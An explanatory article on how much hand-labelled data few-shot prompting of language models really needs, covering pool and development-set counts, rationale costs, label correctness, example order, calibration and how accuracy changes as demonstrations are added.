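# Annotation efficiency in prompting: how far language models depend on hand-made examples

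## In-context examples and what they cost to make

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. People use it by writing a prompt, the text for the model to continue. A prompt can set a task the model wasn't specifically trained for, and it often includes a few solved examples to make the task clear. Someone has to find suitable inputs for those examples, decide on the right answers and, for harder tasks, write out the reasoning. Annotation efficiency is how much accuracy a method gets for each example that people label this way.

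### What a prompt contains

A prompt has up to three parts. An instruction states the task in words. Demonstrations are solved examples, each with an input and its answer. The query is the new input that the user wants answered. The table below shows one arithmetic problem in three forms. It adapts an illustration from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

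| Form | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Solve the problem. *A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. How many are there now?* |
| Few-shot | Solve the problem. *Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now?* 11. *A box holds 4 pens. How many pens do 3 boxes hold?* 12. *A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. How many are there now?* |
| Few-shot with rationales | The same, except that the first answer reads "2 cans of 3 are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11, so 11" and the second "3 boxes of 4 pens are 3 × 4 = 12, so 12". |

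In the original illustration, which has a single demonstration, the model answered 27 when the demonstration gave only a number as its answer, and correctly answered 9 when the demonstration included its working. The working in a demonstration is called a rationale, and the intermediate reasoning the model writes before its own answer is called a chain of thought. A prompt is zero-shot if it has no demonstrations, few-shot if it has a handful, and many-shot if it has dozens to thousands.

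Doing a task from such a prompt goes by the name of in-context learning. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, describe it as performing a new task by inference alone, with the model conditioning on a few input-label pairs. Write the pairs as $(x_1, y_1)$ to $(x_n, y_n)$, the query as $x$ and the instruction as $I$. Where the possible answers form a fixed list, the prediction is

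$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p_\theta\big(y \mid I, f(x_1, y_1), \dots, f(x_n, y_n), x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and $f$ for the template that turns a pair into text. The notation is close to that in *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). The demonstrations appear only to the right of the bar, in the text on which the prediction depends. Since $\theta$ stays the same, the demonstrations have to be included in the prompt for every query. With rationales, each pair becomes a triple $(x_i, r_i, y_i)$, and the model generates its own reasoning before $y$. Fine-tuning, the older method, changes $\theta$ by further training on labelled examples.

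In 2020, fine-tuning typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) saw this as a limit on the use of language models, and tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning. GPT-3's prompt could hold 2,048 tokens (word pieces), which usually left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit. On WebQuestions, its scores in the same three settings were 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5%. The last score was higher than the 37.4% of a fine-tuned T5-11B, a Google model, but lower than the 44.7% of a T5-11B with extra pre-training for question answering.

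Examples with bare answers helped much less on problems that take several steps, and for these Wei and colleagues added rationales. Most of their datasets had no training examples to borrow, so they wrote eight solved word problems by hand and used them for four of their five sets of maths problems. With these eight in the prompt, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, beating a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a separate verifier. Two other co-authors then wrote their own rationales for the same problems. On LaMDA 137B the scores varied with the writer, but every version beat bare answers by a wide margin. Wei and colleagues considered the work of writing so few rationales minimal, but warned that it could be prohibitive at the scale fine-tuning needs.

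Standard advice still includes hand-written examples, but with more reservations than before. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a few well-crafted ones to steer format, tone and structure and to improve accuracy. OpenAI advises users to start zero-shot and add examples if that fails. According to OpenAI guidance quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, often do well without any examples.

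### Three label counts behind "k-shot"

The term "8-shot" gives the number of demonstrations in each prompt. The number of examples that someone had to label can differ from this by a factor of ten or more.

Part of the difference is the example pool. Many systems choose new demonstrations for every query, usually the ones most similar to it. *ALLabel* (2025), a method for finding named entities in text, scores every example in a pool against the query and puts the top k in the prompt. Any example may be the closest match for some query, so all of them need labels. In *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022) noted that earlier work had hardly discussed how much labelling this requires in total, and they reported prompt size and pool size separately. Their prompts, mostly for GPT-J and Codex-davinci-002, held 13.4 demonstrations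 on average, while the labelled pool had either 18 or 100 examples.

Brown and colleagues also used a pool when they evaluated GPT-3, drawing new demonstrations at random from the task's training set for each test item. On average, random draws from a pool of thousands are no better than reusing one random set of the same number of demonstrations for every item, so a user could expect about the same accuracy from far fewer labels. Pool size matters when demonstrations are retrieved by similarity, because a larger pool contains closer matches.

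The rest of the difference is the development set, which contains labelled examples used to compare prompts, such as different wordings of an instruction, but never included in them. Brown and colleagues used a dataset's development set, where it had one, to choose the number of demonstrations. *AraReasoner* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models on Arabic tasks, set aside 300 training examples as a development set whenever a dataset lacked one.

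A system might retrieve 8 demonstrations per query from a pool of 100 labelled examples, after its developers used a development set of 50 more to choose the prompt's wording. Its annotation budget, the total number of examples that people label for the task, is 100 + 50 = 150. The 8 demonstrations are already counted in the pool of 100. The system is accurately called "8-shot", but it needs almost nineteen times that many labelled examples. Comparing more prompts does not increase the budget, because the same development set is reused. Testing twenty candidates takes 1,000 runs of the model but still only 50 labels.

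Fifty examples may also be too few. For a prompt with true accuracy $p$, the score on $m$ examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. At an accuracy of two thirds, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points with 50 examples, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 560. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a system in which several model instances judge whether claims are grounded in evidence. Two sets of prompts for it each got 16 of 24 examples right, but their scores differed by 8.34 points on 120 new examples. Those 120 also needed labels, and an unbiased final score for the system above would likewise require labeled examples beyond its 150.

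*Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) tested models on sorting school maths tasks into four categories, using only two demonstrations per category to avoid burdening teachers. But the researchers chose those eight demonstrations for their similarity to the tasks in the test set. To do the same, a teacher would need a stock of labelled tasks to choose from or would have to write new ones.

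### What rationales add

Explanations often take much longer to make than labels. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed trained annotators as they compared pairs of chatbot replies and then explained their choices aloud. A judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, and the explanation another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes. Marking the passages that support an answer can be cheaper. *ER-Test* (2022) paid crowdworkers 25 cents for a label and 35 cents for a label with its supporting words, based on a rough estimate of how long each would take. But the time needed to mark passages depends heavily on the material. For *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of models that have to justify their answers, annotators needed about 5 minutes to mark up a film review, and medical professionals needed 31 minutes for a document of clinical evidence.

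Suppose, for illustration, that labeling an example takes one minute and writing a rationale takes five more. Development examples don't need rationales, because scoring a prompt requires only the final answers.

| Design | Labels | Rationales | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 fixed demonstrations, no development set | 8 | 8 | 48 minutes |
| 8 fixed demonstrations, development set of 50 | 58 | 8 | 1 hour 38 minutes |
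| 8 per query from a pool of 100, development set of 50 | 150 | 100 | 10 hours 50 minutes |

Wei and colleagues' remark about minimal cost holds for the first two rows. Retrieval requires more annotation, because any example in the pool might be selected for a query, so every one needs a rationale. At the pace of *ERASER*'s medical annotators, a hundred documents would take nearly 52 hours of specialist time.

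In He and colleagues' experiment, models had to predict one particular annotator's judgements. Adding the spoken explanations raised average accuracy across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier from 48.9% to 50.5% on questions of harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. These gains are modest for about six times the work per item. But putting more labelled examples in the prompt would not have been a better use of the time, since going from four demonstrations to eight gained 0.3 points on harmlessness and nothing on helpfulness.

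### The true few-shot argument

If the development set often takes more labelling than the prompt examples, a few-shot score that depends on one is weak evidence of what a model can do with a few examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) made this case in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They distinguish tuned few-shot learning, in which researchers pick prompts and settings on a large held-out set, from true few-shot learning, in which the handful of training examples is all the labelled data. A researcher with hundreds of held-out labels could have trained on them, so the fair comparison for a tuned few-shot method is ordinary supervised training on the same total number of examples.

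To measure how much held-out labels help in choosing a prompt, Perez and colleagues tested nine models, from DistilGPT-2 with 82 million parameters up to GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question from a benchmark called LAMA. Each kind came with about a dozen candidate prompts and five labelled examples. They tried two methods of choosing a prompt from the five examples alone. In cross-validation, they put four examples in the prompt, recorded the probability the model gave to the right answer for the fifth, repeated this with each example left out in turn, and kept the prompt with the best average. The other method, minimum description length, scores each example given only the ones before it. Prompts chosen by either method scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation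 found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to as many as 40 did not consistently improve results in the models they tried it on, which had up to 6.7 billion parameters.

The 5 to 7 points probably overstate the benefit of a real development set, because the "best" prompt here is the one that scored highest on the test items themselves, and the top score among a dozen is partly luck. The models are also from 2019 and 2020. Neither objection affects the paper's advice to count every example that informed any decision about the method, including the wording of the prompt.

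Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that a good method need not choose a single prompt. Their system, PET, fine-tunes a separate small model for each of several hand-written prompts, uses these models together to label unlabelled texts, and trains a final classifier on those labels. Using RoBERTa, 10 or 100 labelled examples and no development set, PET beat even the best of 23 individual prompts. On RAFT, a benchmark of practical tasks without labelled development sets, it came close to non-expert humans on 7 of 11 tasks. These results are good evidence that the development set is avoidable, at least for text classification, but they are not evidence about in-context learning, because PET changes the model's weights and needs unlabelled data (1,000 texts per task in the controlled experiments).

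Skipping the development set without some such device does not make a prompt true few-shot either. A person who rewrites a prompt until the outputs look right is labelling those outputs by eye. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) calls this "manual overfitting", because nobody checks the result on inputs the prompt's writer has not seen. Selection also affects published figures. He et al. had 100 judgements from each annotator on each task, kept 40 as a pool and 60 for scoring, and compared 64 configurations on the 60. Demonstrations added an average of 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness across all configurations. The configuration they recommend added 9.9 and 5.8, but they selected it using the same items. Some of that difference must be real, as prompts with spoken explanations beat the zero-shot baseline in 30 of 32 comparisons, but measuring how much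 would require fresh labels.

### Four possible substitutes

Researchers have tried four ways to replace some or all of this labelling. In selective annotation, people label fewer, better-chosen examples. Su and colleagues choose these with vote-k, an algorithm that picks a varied and representative set from unlabelled data. With self-generated demonstrations, the model writes the examples. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompt the model to write relevant solved examples before it turns to the problem at hand. A prompt optimiser proposes, scores and revises prompts automatically, though some, like the one in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), still score their candidates on a labelled validation set. Finally, several models can work on the same task, and their agreement, or one model's judgement of another's output, replaces an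 answer that a person would have had to supply.

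## What a model takes from the examples in its prompt

Each of these substitutes removes something people used to supply, so it helps to know which parts of a hand-made example a model uses. A prompt might contain several film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative". The examples show the output format, which is one word after each text. The labels show which answers are allowed, and the reviews show what kind of input to expect. The pairing of reviews with labels shows how inputs map to answers. A label can also give the model evidence against what it would have guessed, as when "negative" follows sarcastic praise. The mapping and this evidence are useful only if the labels are correct, but wrong labels show the format, the allowed answers and the kind of input just as well.

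### Prompts with random labels

Min and colleagues measured how much correct labels contribute by replacing them with labels drawn at random from the same set. They put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3, on as many as 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

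In a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time, so the researchers also tried making every label wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the improvement from demonstrations. On classification, it lost nearly 10 points but still beat its zero-shot score.

Other changes did more damage. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an outside corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. If these results held generally, a team could collect unlabelled inputs, attach labels at random and get most of the benefit of few-shot prompting without paying for annotation.

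They don't hold on every task. A reply, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), covers 17 classification datasets with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. It fits a straight line to the results,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

where $y$ is accuracy and $s$ is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels. The slope $\beta_1$ was as high as 0.309 across the datasets together, which means that getting half the labels wrong would cost about 15 points. Individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The steepest was a hate-speech dataset, where switching from correct labels to entirely wrong ones cost GPT-J as much as 80 points.

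Part of the disagreement comes from how the model's answer is scored. Min and colleagues used two methods. One of them, channel scoring, compares how probable the input is under each label, $p(x \mid y)$, instead of how probable each label is given the input, and it is less sensitive to wrong labels. The choice of datasets matters too. Where the slope was below 0.1, models did little better than guessing at best, even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much. Min and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several of their models were no better than guessing on many classification datasets. Their 2.6-point average therefore probably understates the value of correct labels on tasks where demonstrations help.

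Correct labels also matter more when a system picks demonstrations for their similarity to the query. In that setting, *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports a significant drop in performance from random labels on almost all its datasets. Presumably a wrong label on a close match is more misleading than one on an unrelated example. Labels that need no hand annotation would save the most work when a system retrieves demonstrations from a large pool, but wrong labels also do the most harm there.

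### Labels that contradict the model

Random labels follow no rule that a model could learn, but flipped labels do. If every good review in the prompt is labeled "negative", a model that follows the demonstrations will get almost every test item wrong by the normal standard. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this with 16 demonstrations per class in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, because the demonstrations had disrupted the labels' usual meaning without replacing it. Meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" also reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones.

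Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, learned "foo" and "bar" labels better than PaLM. But with every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance.

Evidence on newer small models conflicts. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2, a set of film reviews, when the labels were correct and 47.4%, again about chance, when they were flipped. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot adopt flipped meanings, but the main evidence is a count of predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is always zero because the two labels differ. *Understanding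 In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all of its models, including Zamba2-1.2B and Mamba2-1.3B, learned flipped labels on tasks that involve understanding a given text.

It is unsettled how large a model has to be to follow unusual labels. The models that do this best can learn a team's own conventions from examples, but are also the most likely to copy its labelling mistakes.

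### Missing labels

The set of labels in a prompt can matter more than any single label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models (models without instruction tuning) with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. When all eight demonstrations had the same label, such as "cat", accuracy was 12% or less on test items whose answer was the other label, "dog". Accuracy on these items was 51 to 86% when the demonstrations included both labels. For Qwen3-8B, changing one of the eight labels to "dog" raised accuracy from 0 to 42%.

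Liu also used five nonsense words as labels. Four models placed 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". They treated the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers.

A person who labels the first eight messages to arrive could easily end up with examples of only one label. If a tenth of messages are spam, the chance that eight random messages include no spam is $0.9^8$, or 43%. Making sure that every label appears takes some searching but hardly any extra labelling.

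### Order and calibration

A balanced set of correct labels can still bias a model towards one answer. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review as examples. The model classified 88.5% of test reviews correctly when the negative example came first, but only 51.3% when the positive one did.

They traced this instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt. On factual questions with four demonstrations, it repeated one of the four answers 50.2% of the time, though a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. It also favoured answers near the end of the prompt, so when three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative. Finally, it favoured words that are common in its training data.

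Their remedy, contextual calibration, needs no labels. The user runs the same prompt with an empty input such as "N/A" and treats any departure from an even split as bias. Suppose the empty input gives 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and a real review gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each of the review's probabilities by the matching one for the empty input gives

$$\frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.857 \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 1.333$$

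These add up to 2.190, and dividing by that total gives about 0.39 for "positive" and 0.61 for "negative". The answer changes to "negative" because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review. With two labels, calibration moves the threshold for "positive", here from 0.5 to 0.7.

With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on AG News, a news-topic dataset, from 61.0% to 85.9%. On SST-2 with eight demonstrations, the model already scored about 95%, and calibration made no real difference. The method assumes that the model should give every answer equal probability when the input is empty, which is a poor assumption when one answer is much more common than the others.

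Calibration doesn't remove the effect of example order. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four SST-2 demonstrations on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, and the spread remained wide after calibration. Good orders didn't carry over between models. One that scored 88.7% with GPT-2 XL scored 51.6% with GPT-2 Large.

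Finding a good order with a development set requires labels, so Lu and colleagues had the model write its own test inputs. They discarded the labels it gave those inputs and preferred orders whose predictions on them were spread most evenly across the possible answers. They measured the spread by entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the share of predictions that went to label $v$. This raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy on SST-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for orders chosen using the test labels.

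Order still matters in newer models, but much less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when they changed the order and 2.3 points when they changed the set. Some of this variation is noise, since each score comes from 500 test items. For GPT-2 XL on SST-2, the corresponding figure in Lu and colleagues' results was 10.8 points.

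Li and colleagues could find a nearly optimal order of prompt examples using about 250 labelled development examples, but the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another. That is a lot of labelling to gain a few points, given that the prompts held only 8 to 28 examples.

Fixed rules about example order are not a safe alternative, because the direction of the bias can differ between models. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were biased against labels that appeared late in the prompt, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured them. The 2025 paper's calibration method gained 4.59 and 3.54 points on the two Qwen models, but it requires training on labelled examples.

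### Bringing out what the model can already do

A model's activations can contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. The predictions Liu read from the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B were almost 100% correct even with one-label prompts, but the later layers overrode them. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that well-chosen demonstrations can instead get a model to use information it would otherwise neglect.

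In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use a map only implicit in the prompt. They placed a fruit at each point of a grid and listed the 48 to 80 fruits passed on a random walk between neighbouring points. A few pairs of fruits then illustrated a move of two steps to the right, and the model had to make the same move from another fruit. Earlier work had found that models fail at this even though their activations encode the grid. Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 complete solved problems to the prompt, each with the fruits arranged differently, and accuracy improved for nine models from seven families.

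To find out why, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell which fruits were neighbours. In three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the probe did equally well however many examples the prompt contained, so the examples had not improved the model's map. But erasing the map from the activations hurt performance more when the prompt contained examples, which is evidence that the model was relying on the map more. They add that shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the candidate fruits, account for part of the improvement.

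The demonstrations came from different arrangements of fruit, and demonstrations from differently shaped grids helped too. Scores also rose on web-navigation tasks and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, when the demonstrations came from other websites and puzzles. The ARC-AGI result is weak evidence because it was scored by the share of correct pixels, and copying the input grid scores 51% on the first version of the test. If the effect holds more widely, people could reuse solved examples from related problems instead of labelling new ones.

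Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, studied models that take images as well as text. Such models often answer "two" when shown a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs it has. The researchers collected 650 ordinary images and 510 that contradict expectations, covering five tasks such as counting legs and naming colours. They tested Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 235 billion parameters, giving them 0 to 32 demonstrations in the prompt. They balanced the answers in the demonstrations so that a model couldn't improve its score just by repeating the most frequent one.

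With 16 demonstrations, the 235B model gained 27.2 points on the contradictory images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32B model gained 15.1 points on the contradictory images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Four other model families at around 30 billion parameters also improved on the two kinds of image combined.

If the examples had only taught the answer format, both kinds of image should have benefited. The ordinary images had less room for improvement, which could explain some of the gap, but another experiment supports the idea that the model's expectations interfered with its answers. The researchers blocked the parts of the image representation that encoded the expected answer, such as those that read as "peacock". This raised the leg-counting accuracy of Gemma-4 31B from 40.9% to 58.8% without any demonstrations.

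Demonstrations also lowered accuracy in some cases. The two large Qwen3-VL models became 6 to 7 points worse at counting the legs of ordinary animals. When the task was to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, where no expectation interferes, demonstrations didn't reliably help, and accuracy fell for some counts. A few examples can get a model to use a skill it already has, but they are a poor way to teach it a new one.

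### Inputs without answers

If the examples mainly bring out a skill the model already has, their answers may be unnecessary. In unsupervised in-context learning, the prompt shows example inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ without answers, and the model predicts from $p(y \mid I, x_1, \dots, x_n, x)$. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments by Agarwal and colleagues in which a list of unsolved problems substantially improved performance. For familiar kinds of task, such as sheets of maths problems, the problems alone may be enough to indicate which skills are needed. On this account, answers are necessary only when the task is truly new, and Lampinen and colleagues think the method might sometimes work even then.

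By contrast, Min and colleagues had found that inputs without labels gave little or no benefit to GPT-J or to MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 trained for in-context learning. The likely reason is that a list of reviews without labels naturally continues with another review, and nothing in the examples shows that the model should produce a label. An instruction can supply that information. The method then needs no annotation, although someone still has to collect suitable inputs.

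### What an instruction could do instead

Min and colleagues suspected that instructions and demonstrations both mainly serve to point the model to a task it can already perform. Lampinen and colleagues likewise treat following an instruction as a form of in-context learning. They note that a description alone sometimes works nearly as well as few-shot prompting, though using both often works better. How well an instruction can replace examples depends on what the examples provided.

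| What examples supply | Must their answers be right? | Could an instruction supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | No | Usually |
| Label set | No | Yes, by listing the labels |
| Kind of input | No | Partly, and unlabelled inputs can add the rest |
| Mapping from input to answer | Yes | If the rule is familiar or easy to state |
| Evidence against expectations | Yes | Perhaps, if people know what to warn about |

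In Krishna Kumar's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% on SST-2 when told to classify reviews as POS or NEG without any examples, and eight correct demonstrations added only 2.1 points. On AG News, however, 12.9% of its zero-shot answers matched none of the labels. When the task was to spot duplicate questions, accuracy rose from 40.6% with the instruction alone to 78.4% with correct demonstrations, but it still reached 71.6% with flipped labels. About four fifths of that gain didn't depend on correct labels, so a better instruction might have achieved much of it.

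The mapping is harder to replace when people can't easily put it into words. Matsutani and colleagues used pairs of fruits to show the move because "right" changes its meaning when the grid is rotated or reflected. One annotator's sense of which chatbot reply is more helpful, which He and colleagues tried to predict, is probably also hard to put into words.

Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle whether a model needs examples to overcome its wrong expectations. They used the same instruction at every number of demonstrations, so the gains they found don't show how well an explicit warning about unusual animals would have worked. Such a warning takes one sentence, but someone has to know in advance where the model's expectations will be wrong. The case for examples is weaker still in maths, where strong models largely ignore chain-of-thought examples.

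## How accuracy changes with more examples on classification tasks

If the examples in a prompt only show which task to do, and the model can already do it, accuracy should level off after a handful. If the model has to learn the labels from the examples, as with a bank's own list of complaint categories, accuracy should keep rising as more are added. Researchers have seen both patterns on classification tasks, and a third in which accuracy rises and then falls. The pattern determines how many examples are worth labeling.

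### Steady gains

Adding examples keeps raising accuracy for longest when a task has many possible labels. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) covers five datasets of short questions and requests. One of them, TREC, has six labels for types of question, and another, Clinic-150, has 151 labels for what a user wants, such as a meal suggestion. One of the models tested was a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to prompts of up to 80,000 tokens, enough for about 2,000 examples. Going from 10 random examples to 1,000 raised its accuracy by 36.8 points on average, and by as much as 50.8.

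In this study, a curve counts as saturated once accuracy reaches 95% of its maximum. For this model, that took 75 demonstrations on TREC, 500 on each of two datasets with 50 and 68 labels, 750 on Banking-77 (customer queries with 77 labels), and 1,000 on Clinic-150.

Part of the reason is that random examples take a long time to cover a long list of labels. If $C$ labels are equally common, the chance that a given label appears among $n$ random examples is

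$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^n$$

If examples are drawn at random from 151 equally common labels, 10 examples cover an average of 6% of the labels, 100 cover 49% and 1,000 cover 99.9%. With six labels, 10 examples cover 84%. Someone who deliberately labelled one example of each intent could cover Clinic-150 with 151 examples. But coverage doesn't fully explain when accuracy levels off. When Bertsch and colleagues removed half the labels, accuracy on Clinic-150 levelled off with the prompt 23% full instead of 50%, while accuracy on the 50-label version of TREC levelled off slightly later than before.

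The gains were also large because most of the models had no instruction tuning and the prompts contained no instruction, so the demonstrations had to convey the whole task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B were given 50 to 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150, and their accuracy levelled off quite early. Some of the improvement came from producing fewer invalid labels, which listing the labels in the instruction might also have achieved.

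In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved steadily on classification tasks with up to 128 demonstrations, but not on reasoning tasks. Their graphs show scores in standard deviations, so readers can't tell how many points the extra examples added.

The order of examples matters less when there are this many. In Bertsch and colleagues' experiments, shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek et al., 2024) compared a random order with putting the most similar examples first or last, and average scores on five classification datasets stayed between 53.4% and 53.9%. The exception is grouping by label, which lowered the accuracy of a Llama-2 model with a 32,000-token context window by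 25.7 points when it was given 1,169 examples from Clinic-150. A team whose examples come from a spreadsheet sorted by label can avoid this by shuffling them first.

Bertsch and colleagues also tested whether the model combines the examples into a general rule or looks up the ones that resemble the query. They restricted the model's attention so that each example could attend only to a few nearby blocks, while the query could still attend to every example. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of the accuracy with full attention, which suggests that the model mostly looks examples up. If so, labeling another example helps if it more closely matches some future query.

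On Banking-77, retrieving similar examples helped most when the prompt had few demonstrations. Choosing demonstrations by shared words beat random choice by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Even the one-demonstration prompt relied on many labels, because the search ran over the full training set of about 10,000 labelled queries.

A team with that many labels could also fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on far more examples than a prompt could hold gave the highest accuracy on most of the datasets. But on Clinic-150, fine-tuning never beat prompting with the same number of examples, even though the researchers picked the fine-tuned version with the highest test score.

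### Plateaus

Accuracy levels off after fewer examples when a task has few possible labels. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested models on detecting illicit promotion online and reports that 16 to 32 examples were enough for a yes-or-no decision, with diminishing gains after that, while accuracy on the version with several categories kept rising without a clear limit.

On some tasks, most of the benefit comes from the first example of each label. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) asked five open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-9B, to assign texts to reading levels. The four collections had 3 to 13 levels, so one example per level required 3 to 13 labels. The average rank correlation between the models' ratings and the official levels rose from 0.603 with no examples to 0.646 with one per level, then fell to 0.640 with two and 0.634 with three. But the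 share of texts placed at exactly the right level kept rising. The additional examples helped the models use the scale correctly but didn't help them tell which of two texts was harder.

The first example helped less for models that reason before they answer, adding 0.016 to their correlation compared with 0.080 for models that answered directly, although the gap was much smaller on the other measures. The average also doesn't show a steady decline from 0.797 to 0.751 on Newsela, the collection with the longest texts. Truncation may explain some of that decline, because at least one prompt cut off the text to be rated for a quarter of the Newsela documents.

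Even the first few examples can leave a recent reasoning model's accuracy almost unchanged. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 had to predict which of two research ideas would perform better. Adding three examples changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point at each of three levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, accuracy went from 61.1% to 60.4%. Models with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on thousands of labelled pairs, were more accurate than GPT-5, so the labels contained useful information that three examples in a prompt did not provide.

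Accuracy can also plateau because a model is limited in how well it can use its examples. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), models classified rows of data tables. Going from 8 to 512 labelled rows improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 4.7% and o3-mini's by about 1.8%, though o3-mini's accuracy fell after 64 rows. A model with extra training on this kind of prompt gained more than 15%, so the additional rows did contain useful information.

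### Rise and fall

In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call the third pattern over-prompting. They had models classify software requirements, which are sentences that state either what a program must do (functional) or qualities it must have, such as speed and security (non-functional). They used the PROMISE dataset and the PURE dataset, which has 6,118 labelled sentences, and put up to 160 examples in a prompt.

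They selected the examples in three ways: at random, by similarity of meaning, and by TF-IDF, which compares the words in two sentences and gives rare words more weight. TF-IDF worked best for six of the seven models. With this method, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B peaked on PURE at about 5 to 20 examples and then gradually declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and Llama-3.2-3B got worse from the start.

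The models differed more when they sorted PROMISE into 12 classes. Gemma and both Llama models declined steeply, the two GPT models had no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3 improved notably between 120 and 160 examples. Over-prompting therefore depends on the model and the task, and the smaller models in this group were more prone to it. The 5 to 20 examples that gave peak performance also came from a larger labelled pool.

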